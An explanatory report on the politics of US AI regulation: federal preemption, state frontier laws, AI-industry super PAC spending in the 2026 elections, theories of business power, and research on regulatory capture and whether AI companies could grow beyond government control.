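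Maloy said the bill would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Nine months earlier, the White House had lobbied Utah's legislative leaders against Fiefia's bill. Republican support for state AI laws evidently outlasted the fight over the moratorium, though one Republican sponsor is not evidence that many others would vote for a federal floor.

By the start of December, Trahan had announced a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would make its rules a floor too. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published in July, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office had said that one of the bill's purposes was to set a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state laws. The revision would abandon that purpose, so Obernolte and the other Republican sponsors would have less reason to support the bill.

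Under a floor, companies would also lose the benefit of the bargain, because they would have to follow both federal and state rules. The extra burden might be modest at first, since SB 53 lets California accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. But other states might not do the same, and California could pass stricter rules later.

### How the new Congress changes the bargain

Republicans keep control of both chambers until 3 January 2027, when any bill that has not passed expires. After that, Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote, so preemption cannot pass without their consent. Rijo (2026) concludes in *Democrats win Congress* that the election result upends Republican plans to preempt state AI laws.

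Trump can veto any bill Democrats pass, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes the threat of a veto will push Congress toward light regulation.

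Congress will more likely pass nothing, which would leave the state laws in force and let states add more. Companies that want a single national rule therefore have to offer Democrats more than they did in 2025. Democrats also have a reason to compromise, because most states have no frontier law and no state can suspend a dangerous model across the country. If Trump will sign strong safety rules only in exchange for preemption, Democrats may have to choose between a federal law that limits state rules and no federal law.

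Trahan plans to pursue independent testing of leading models and a law clarifying when AI companies are liable for harm. The liability law would contradict the White House framework. Zoe Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047, is seeking to chair the House Science Committee, one of the two committees that received the FRONTIER Act. She says Democrats will develop "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". Even without new laws, committee chairs can make company executives testify under oath.

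Democrats were still setting out their priorities when the Associated Press published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) on 4 December. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that legislation was much more likely than people expected because a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

Mills added that Democrats could put AI rules into a must-pass bill, the tactic that failed for Republicans in 2025. Trump would then have to accept the rules or veto the whole bill. In December 2020 he vetoed another must-pass bill, the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from liability for their users' posts. Congress overrode him.

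## Election spending by AI companies and their opponents

In August 2025, the month after the Senate removed the moratorium, AI executives and investors launched a political network called Leading the Future. Its main organization is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them.

### How a super PAC can influence legislators it never attacks

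If such a network has $100 million and spends $8 million against each candidate it opposes, it can afford about 12 of these campaigns, while Congress has 535 members. But members who see a colleague lose after supporting AI regulation don't know who will be next, and many may decide that a safety bill isn't worth the risk. If they drop the bill, the network doesn't need to spend money campaigning against them.

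For this to work, other legislators have to know why the network attacked someone and believe that the money made a difference. The advertisements can be about whatever is most likely to change votes, since voters don't have to know the network's reason.

The cryptocurrency industry tried this approach first. The industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, built up a huge cash reserve to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules and reward allies in both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Crypto groups spent at least $133 million on federal races in 2024, according to The Intercept (2024). Fairshake took credit when Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, lost his seat that year.

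Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. Molly White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of its dominance, and that they now have less reason to be afraid.

### Who paid for the committees

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Leading the Future backs Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. Its stated goal is to elect members of both parties who support a federal AI policy, so that companies don't face different rules in each state (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

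OpenAI's position was more mixed than its president's donation suggests, since the company supported Illinois's audit law in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

How much Leading the Future raised is unclear. In April 2026, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). An NPR report in June, carried by WYSU (2026), put the figure at over $75 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. If so, the public filings don't fully account for the network's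 money.

Meta set up its own super PACs, including some for Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Particle News reports that Meta put $45 million into one called the American Technology Excellence Project and $65 million into newer partisan committees. The second figure may include the first, so Meta's total could be from $65 million to $110 million. In 2025, Meta complained about fragmented state rules, and it has a reason to care who sits in state legislatures as long as Congress does not override those rules.

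Public First, which wants stronger AI safeguards, started a few months after Leading the Future in order to counter it. It also has a committee for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", so it could accept preemption if the federal rules were strong enough. Dario Amodei had proposed a similar arrangement in 2025.

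Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First from spending Anthropic's money on elections, according to Sledge. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a grant for public education frees Public First to spend more of its other donations on campaigns. In May, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that nobody had disclosed who was funding Public First's super PACs. Sledge later listed Amodei as a $1 million donor.

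*AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026) cites two estimates of total spending by AI super PACs on the 2026 federal elections. Transformer counts $72.3 million, including nearly $28 million from groups that want less regulation, and White's Tech Influence Watch counts about $79 million. If Transformer classified the groups correctly, those that want less regulation spent well under half of its total, even though one of them, Leading the Future, had raised at least $75 million. Neither estimate includes Meta's spending on state races.

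### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him before the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports Bores's warning that the money would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. White, interviewed for the NPR report, also thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates, because one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law.

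Public First then spent about $15 million to help Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future had spent against him. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

The two networks' early advertisements across several states mostly avoided AI and discussed immigration, Trump and health care, according to Particle News. Bores was vulnerable on immigration in a Democratic primary because he had worked for Palantir, a data analysis company involved in immigration enforcement. He said he had quit over the company's immigration enforcement work. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir.

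Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)) and also campaigned on AI safety. The industry spent $8.1 million opposing Bores, but the winner supported the law too. Axios also reports an ally's claim that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future targeted him. An ally has reason to say so, but if it is true, Bores gained support while under attack. The field was crowded, and he might well have lost to Lasher without any AI money on either side.

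Leading the Future could still point out that it had opposed Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, and that he had lost. But the race was a mixed warning to legislators considering similar bills, because Bores had also attracted national attention and $15 million in support. That support is an important difference from 2024, when the crypto industry's Fairshake had no rival of similar size.

### Scott Wiener and Nancy Pelosi's seat

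Leading the Future does not appear to have spent anything against Scott Wiener when he ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco, although his role in SB 1047 and SB 53 made him an obvious target. Much of the AI money in the race supported him.

According to Legis1, Public First Action gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC supporting Wiener. Abundant Future spent much of its money attacking Saikat Chakrabarti, a rival to Wiener's left. Wiener's financial backers also included Larsen and Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, which had campaigned against SB 1047. Gazetteer SF reports that a second super PAC had spent more than $260,000 supporting Wiener by the end of March, and that individual donors had given his campaign more than $3.5 million.

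Chakrabarti said that the "AI lobby" was bankrolling Wiener because Wiener had met its lobbyists and weakened his bill until it was "practically meaningless", according to New India Abroad. The charge has some basis, since Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 and then wrote a lighter bill, SB 53. But "meaningless" is an exaggeration, because SB 53 requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Wiener campaigned as the first American legislator to take on large technology companies and pass "sweeping AI guardrails" (Scott Wiener's campaign, *Scott Wiener’s Tech Platform*, 2026).

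Wiener won about 41 percent of the vote in the June primary, ahead of Chakrabarti and Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, according to Prediction Edge. He faced Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, in November (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Chan conceded the day after the election (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

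Wiener probably won mainly for reasons other than AI policy. He already represented San Francisco in the state Senate and had raised a lot of money. He also opposed two proposed wealth taxes, which matched the priorities of two top donors to a super PAC supporting him, according to The Intercept (2026). His victory shows that writing SB 1047 had not ended his career. Leading the Future may have stayed out of the race because he was the favorite and a costly failure would have made its threats less credible.

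### Safe bets and contested races

A super PAC can raise its success rate by spending modest sums on candidates who are going to win anyway. After the midterms, Fairshake claimed it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White found its candidates had won all 74 races where they were favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Leading the Future also supported favorites. In the Democratic primary for Massachusetts's 6th district, Think Big spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh, who led by 15 to 20 points (White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). Nearly all the candidates the two networks backed won their primaries, and Bores was the most expensive exception.

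By Sledge's count, the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly on competitive races. He attributes $21.3 million of that, or 42 percent, to the Bores race, slightly less than the other reports imply. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had $34 million in the bank then. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million.

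The table covers the contested November races in which Sataua or White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found money from one of the two networks. Some of the spending was in the candidate's primary.

| Network | Race | Spending | Outcome for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, with Building the Future | South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
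| Leading the Future | Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| Leading the Future | Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Public First | Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Public First | Florida 25th | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Public First | Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
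| Public First | Nebraska Senate | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

Leading the Future backed the winner in one of its four races, and about 4 percent of its money in those races went to that candidate. Public First backed the winner in two of four, with about a third of its money on the winning side. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

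Every losing candidate in the table was a Republican, in a year when Democrats took both chambers of Congress and won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas. AI money was not enough to elect these candidates, but in such a year their losses do not show that it reduced their vote. Two of the three successful spending efforts helped Democrats.

South Carolina offers the best evidence that the money could backfire. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and beat her by about four points. On the same day, voters nationwide rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Those votes are only indirect evidence of what people think about AI companies' election spending, because a voter can oppose a data center over its noise or electricity use without caring who pays for campaign ads. But they help explain why a candidate would want to link her opponent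 to the industry.

### What the advertisements said

In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Its advertisement praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026). He won his primary. In Illinois, where Think Big was active, AI and crypto groups promised Democratic voters that the candidates they backed would fight Trump (Fortune, 2026).

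The same network could benefit from support for Trump in one state and opposition to him in another. But such victories are little evidence of whether voters want a single national AI law. A member of Congress who won by promising to fight Trump has no mandate from voters to preempt state AI laws, but may feel indebted to the group that paid for the advertisements.

Some groups did campaign on AI. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that Public First mentioned preemption in its advertisements about Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida.

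### Whether legislators changed course

There is little evidence so far that the spending deterred legislators from regulating AI. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously two months after AI super PACs campaigned in the state's congressional primaries. That is a weak test, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so voting for it was unlikely to provoke either side. New York's legislators weakened the RAISE Act after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores, but they did so at Governor Hochul's insistence.

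Members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost, and Lori Trahan later moved to loosen its limits on states. By December, Leading the Future still did not have the federal law it wanted.

These examples don't include legislators who decided not to act, the group that deterrence would mostly affect. A state senator who quietly decides not to introduce a safety bill leaves no record, and might have dropped it for reasons other than election spending.

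Researchers could look for signs that the spending deters legislators by checking which state legislators who sponsored AI safety bills in 2025, before Leading the Future existed, went on to sponsor another. If it does, those planning to run for Congress should have stopped sponsoring such bills more often than similar colleagues with no such plans. Abandoned drafts and testimony from former staff could help show why they stopped.

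Voting records would be harder to interpret. If members of Congress who received help from Leading the Future later vote for preemption, the network may have picked people who already agreed with it. White found the same problem with crypto. Three House Democrats in safe or likely seats each received about $1 million from the industry after voting for its two most important bills, so the money may have rewarded their votes instead of changing them.

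The money could also affect legislation through party leaders, who decide which bills reach a vote and want to protect vulnerable members. The Nation argues that the spending makes it impossible for those leaders to miss what the industries want. A Senate committee advanced the crypto industry's main bill in May 2026, after months of negotiation. But Republican leaders left AI preemption out of the 2025 defense bill even though Leading the Future had already announced its $100 million.

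## Theories of when business wins, compared with these fights

Election spending has not yet brought the AI industry the federal law it wants. Some political scientists would have expected this, because they have concluded from their research that money matters less to business victories than most people assume. Four explanations of when business wins make different, testable predictions about the AI fights.

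### Four explanations

Pepper Culpepper's theory of "quiet politics" is that business wins when the public is not watching. *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2010) says that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", with salience meaning how much the public cares about an issue. Few voters follow subjects such as corporate takeover rules, so legislators tend to leave them to the managers who know most about them. *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of his research, describes a Dutch committee on takeovers that managers dominated. The committee preserved companies' defenses against hostile bids, which the managers cared about most, although it might seem to have failed.

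Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, attributes managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference rather than to campaign donations. If he is right, AI companies should do best on technical questions that few people follow, and worse once a question is in the news.

Charles Lindblom thought business had power even when it did not lobby. A government cannot order people to invest or hire, so it has to give them reasons to. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly 2007) summarizes his argument that many reforms automatically bring a punishment, such as unemployment or a sluggish economy. Officials who foresee it drop the reform. This is called structural power, and it implies that politicians will treat an industry most gently where the economy depends on it most.

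Lindblom did not believe that business always wins. *The Structural Power of Business* (Marsh, Akram and Birkett, 2016) explains that he thought governments also had things companies need, including control over policy. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper, 2016) makes a similar point about large banks, which depend on access to the American market as much as the American government depends on them.

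A third explanation is that defending existing policy is easier than changing it. Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists followed 98 randomly chosen national issues between 1999 and 2002. According to Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, they and their students went through 20,000 lobbying reports and interviewed more than 300 people. Their book, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, reports that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

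*Does Money Buy Power* (2007) found that businesses had more resources than other groups, but both sides of an issue often had a lot of money. Existing policy may also already reflect the advantages wealthy groups had in the past. Hillier's *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work* applies this kind of research to AI. Committees and floor votes give opponents many chances to stop a proposal, and 81 percent of US advocates defending the status quo reported some success, compared with 41 percent of those seeking change. The side that wants to keep the existing law should therefore usually win, whichever side the industry is on.

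Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* argues that business loses legislative battles unless the public supports it, even when companies act together. Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a position, according to *American Affairs*. Companies tend to unite over issues such as taxes, air pollution and product liability. These issues also get the most media attention, so voters learn about them and politicians have a reason to resist the companies. Smith's theory predicts that a united AI industry will lose when most of the public disagrees with it.

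### The predictions and the outcomes

In the table, the SB 1047 veto and Colorado's replacement law count as business victories, and the removal of the moratorium counts as a defeat. SB 53 was a partial defeat because it created new duties but left out the ones companies had fought hardest.

| Explanation | SB 1047 veto | Moratorium removed | Colorado's replacement law | SB 53 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
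| Quiet politics | Does not fit: the bill was highly visible, but the industry won | Fits: the deal collapsed as opponents drew attention to it | Probably fits: a technical law that few voters followed | Unclear: a quieter fight, but the bill still passed |
| Structural power | Fits: California depends on AI companies | Does not fit: fear of lost investment did not save it | Probably fits: a tech-friendly governor and forecasts of lost jobs | Partly fits: the law passed, but it was light |
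| Status quo advantage | Fits: the industry was defending existing law | Fits: the industry wanted a change | Does not fit: business got an enacted law replaced | Does not fit: the bill's supporters changed the law |
| United business loses without public support | Does not fit: the Chamber of Commerce won against majority opinion | Fits, but the polling evidence is weak | Unclear: no good evidence on public opinion | No prediction: the companies were divided |

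None of the four theories explains every outcome. Colorado is hard to classify under the status quo theory because the 2024 Act was already law, but no company had yet had to obey it. Business was defending the status quo if that means the absence of any duties, and seeking to change it if that means the Act. The second reading makes more sense because the Act would have taken effect on 30 June if legislators had done nothing.

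### A popular bill that failed

SB 1047 is the most awkward case for Culpepper, because it was both prominent and popular and still failed.

A defender of the theory could reply that a bill can be popular without being salient, and that the polls put little electoral pressure on Newsom. The final decision was also his alone, and he could listen to lobbyists in private. This is plausible, but if researchers decide how salient an issue was only after they know who won, no case could count against the theory. They would need to choose a measure of salience in advance, such as the number of news articles or the share of voters who call AI a top concern.

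Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, accepts that business can win even when the public is paying attention. Swiss business associations helped defeat an inheritance tax in a popular vote by arguing that it would kill small and medium-sized firms. Opponents of SB 1047 made a similar argument about startups. The polls suggest that they did not persuade most Californians, but unlike the Swiss associations, they only had to persuade the governor.

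The moratorium fits the theory of quiet politics much better. Some House members had not noticed it when they voted, and it failed after opponents publicized it. However, in *Seductive Salience*, Leicht warns against expecting AI's growing prominence to settle such fights and predicts that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI". The moratorium supports him in one respect, because worries about frontier AI had little to do with its removal.

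Structural power explains the veto more easily. Before criticizing the bill, Newsom noted in his veto message, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full, that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But California depended on the same companies a year later, when he signed SB 53, so structural power may explain why he wanted a lighter law but not why he wanted a law at all.

Comparing states also gives mixed results. Illinois has the strictest of the three frontier laws and no leading frontier developer is based there, as the theory would predict. But California has the most to lose and still passed a frontier law, while most other states have no such developer either and have not passed one.

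It is also impossible to tell from the veto whether fear of economic harm or a preference for existing law mattered more. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that many people in Sacramento could not predict how SB 1047 would affect the industry, and that they may have "decided to err on the side of caution". That uncertainty would give an official reason both to fear lost investment and to leave existing law unchanged.

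SB 53 looks less like an exception to the status quo theory when viewed over a longer period. After the veto, Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored SB 1047, told the Los Angeles Times that the bill's failure showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". A year later, SB 53, which her organization also sponsored, became law. The Progressive Policy Institute points out that Baumgartner's team followed issues for only four years and saw significantly more policy changes after four years than after two. A study of SB 1047 that ended in 2024 would have recorded only a defeat, although the bill's supporters got a weaker law about 19 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

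Whether SB 1047 fits Smith's theory depends on how one measures unity. Smith used the Chamber of Commerce's position, and the Chamber opposed the bill, so by his measure the veto counts against the theory. But Anthropic gave the bill qualified approval, Elon Musk supported it, and the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the debate exposed rifts among technology companies. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reports that the technology industry also could not keep a united voice in past debates, because companies of different sizes had different business models and incentives.

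### What four cases cannot settle

Four outcomes are too few to choose between four theories, especially because the outcomes are not independent. For example, Wiener wrote SB 53 in response to the veto, so the bill's passage was partly a result of the industry's earlier victory. The four fights are also among the most famous over AI law, whereas Baumgartner's team chose issues at random to avoid studying only famous ones.

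Pluribus News reports that Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, effectively killed an AI bill in 2024 by threatening to veto it. A list of vetoes would miss that industry victory, even though the threat was public. Other bargaining, such as a private warning to a bill's sponsor, may leave no public record.

Bills that nobody introduced are the hardest to study. Even Baumgartner's random sample could include only issues that somebody was already lobbying on, and the authors noted, according to the Cato Institute's review of their book, that the concerns of the poor were missing from the congressional agenda. Companies may also influence what legislators consider worth proposing. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for this influence by examining which assumptions about technology and the public interest dominated six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Transcripts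 can show that senators and executives shared an assumption, but not that the senators got it from the executives.

### Research on AI lobbying and capture

Most research on the AI industry's influence describes companies' methods but does not measure how well they work. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is an early account based on 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. It counts a policy as regulatory capture only if the policy is harmful and resulted from industry influence, so a good law that companies lobbied for does not count.

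The experts disagreed about what the public interest required, naming 14 different goals for AI regulation, but they agreed more about companies' methods. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9. Only four experts named donations and gifts as an important method, though another expected them to become one, and Leading the Future launched 18 months later.

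Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly about weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. None suggested that companies were trying to change the institutions that regulate AI. Preemption arguably changes those institutions, and OpenAI and Google were asking for it by March 2025.

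The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Their counts show which methods the experts considered important but don't show whether those methods changed a law.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, but it warns of capture by other groups. Lawyers, media companies, health care providers and others whose income AI threatens could pressure a central AI regulator. SAG-AFTRA's letter in favor of SB 1047, which focused on actors' own interests, gives this view some support.

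Lobbying data are hard to interpret. AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). That is about a quarter of what all organizations spent on lobbying in California in 2024. Hillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, tried to use federal disclosures to see who was lobbying on particular AI issues, but found that nearly all the filings on preemption were irrelevant. Most preemption filings from before mid-2025 concerned financial institutions. Counting filings that mention preemption would therefore exaggerate how long and how hard the AI industry had lobbied for it.

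*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, using 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. Comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and those from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone allow companies to capture regulators. Trade associations, however, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave the detailed legal arguments to their associations.

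Tran and colleagues also suggest that businesses most often cite their own research, but in the study's data, universities produced 40 percent of the research that businesses cited and businesses produced 16 percent. The study covers only written comments to federal agencies and does not measure whether those comments changed a rule. Governors and legislators decided the fights over SB 1047 and the moratorium, often after private conversations.

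Who supplies evidence matters more when officials ask for "evidence-based" policy, as Newsom did after the veto. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a prominent article calling for such policy and found that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. The five included a Meta vice president and co-founders of several AI firms. They should have disclosed these ties, but their failure to do so does not make the article's argument wrong.

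In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues make the broadest claims. They listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation and found 249 examples in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Others included complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest. All three resemble arguments companies made for preemption.

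Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they also say their study does not measure how much capture there is. Journalists choose which events to report, so 249 examples from the news cannot show how common these methods are or whether they succeed. The paper also wrongly describes Trump's executive order as banning state AI regulations.

### Whether developers could escape government control

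Some researchers worry that AI companies could eventually become too powerful to regulate. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies could use advanced systems internally to gain abilities that mostly only states have now, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and cyberweapons. Governments might also come to depend on those systems, which would give the companies political power even if they didn't seek it.

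*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, counts the influence of AI companies among them but rates it as reversible. He considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because nobody could be sure of deleting every copy. He also argues that company influence and society's dependence on AI make each other worse.

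Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, puts more weight on the power governments still have over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves, but he agrees that a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. He also writes that technology companies accept regulation in theory but oppose every specific proposal. That overstates AI companies' opposition, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI supported the Illinois audit law.

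The state frontier laws support Chesterman's view that governments can still impose duties on these companies. They are a poor test of Barnett's concern. SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases, but it never took effect, so no government in these fights tried to stop a company from training or releasing a model. If Barnett is right about what can be reversed, a lobbying victory that delays regulation by a year does lasting damage mainly if a company creates or releases a catastrophically dangerous model during that year.
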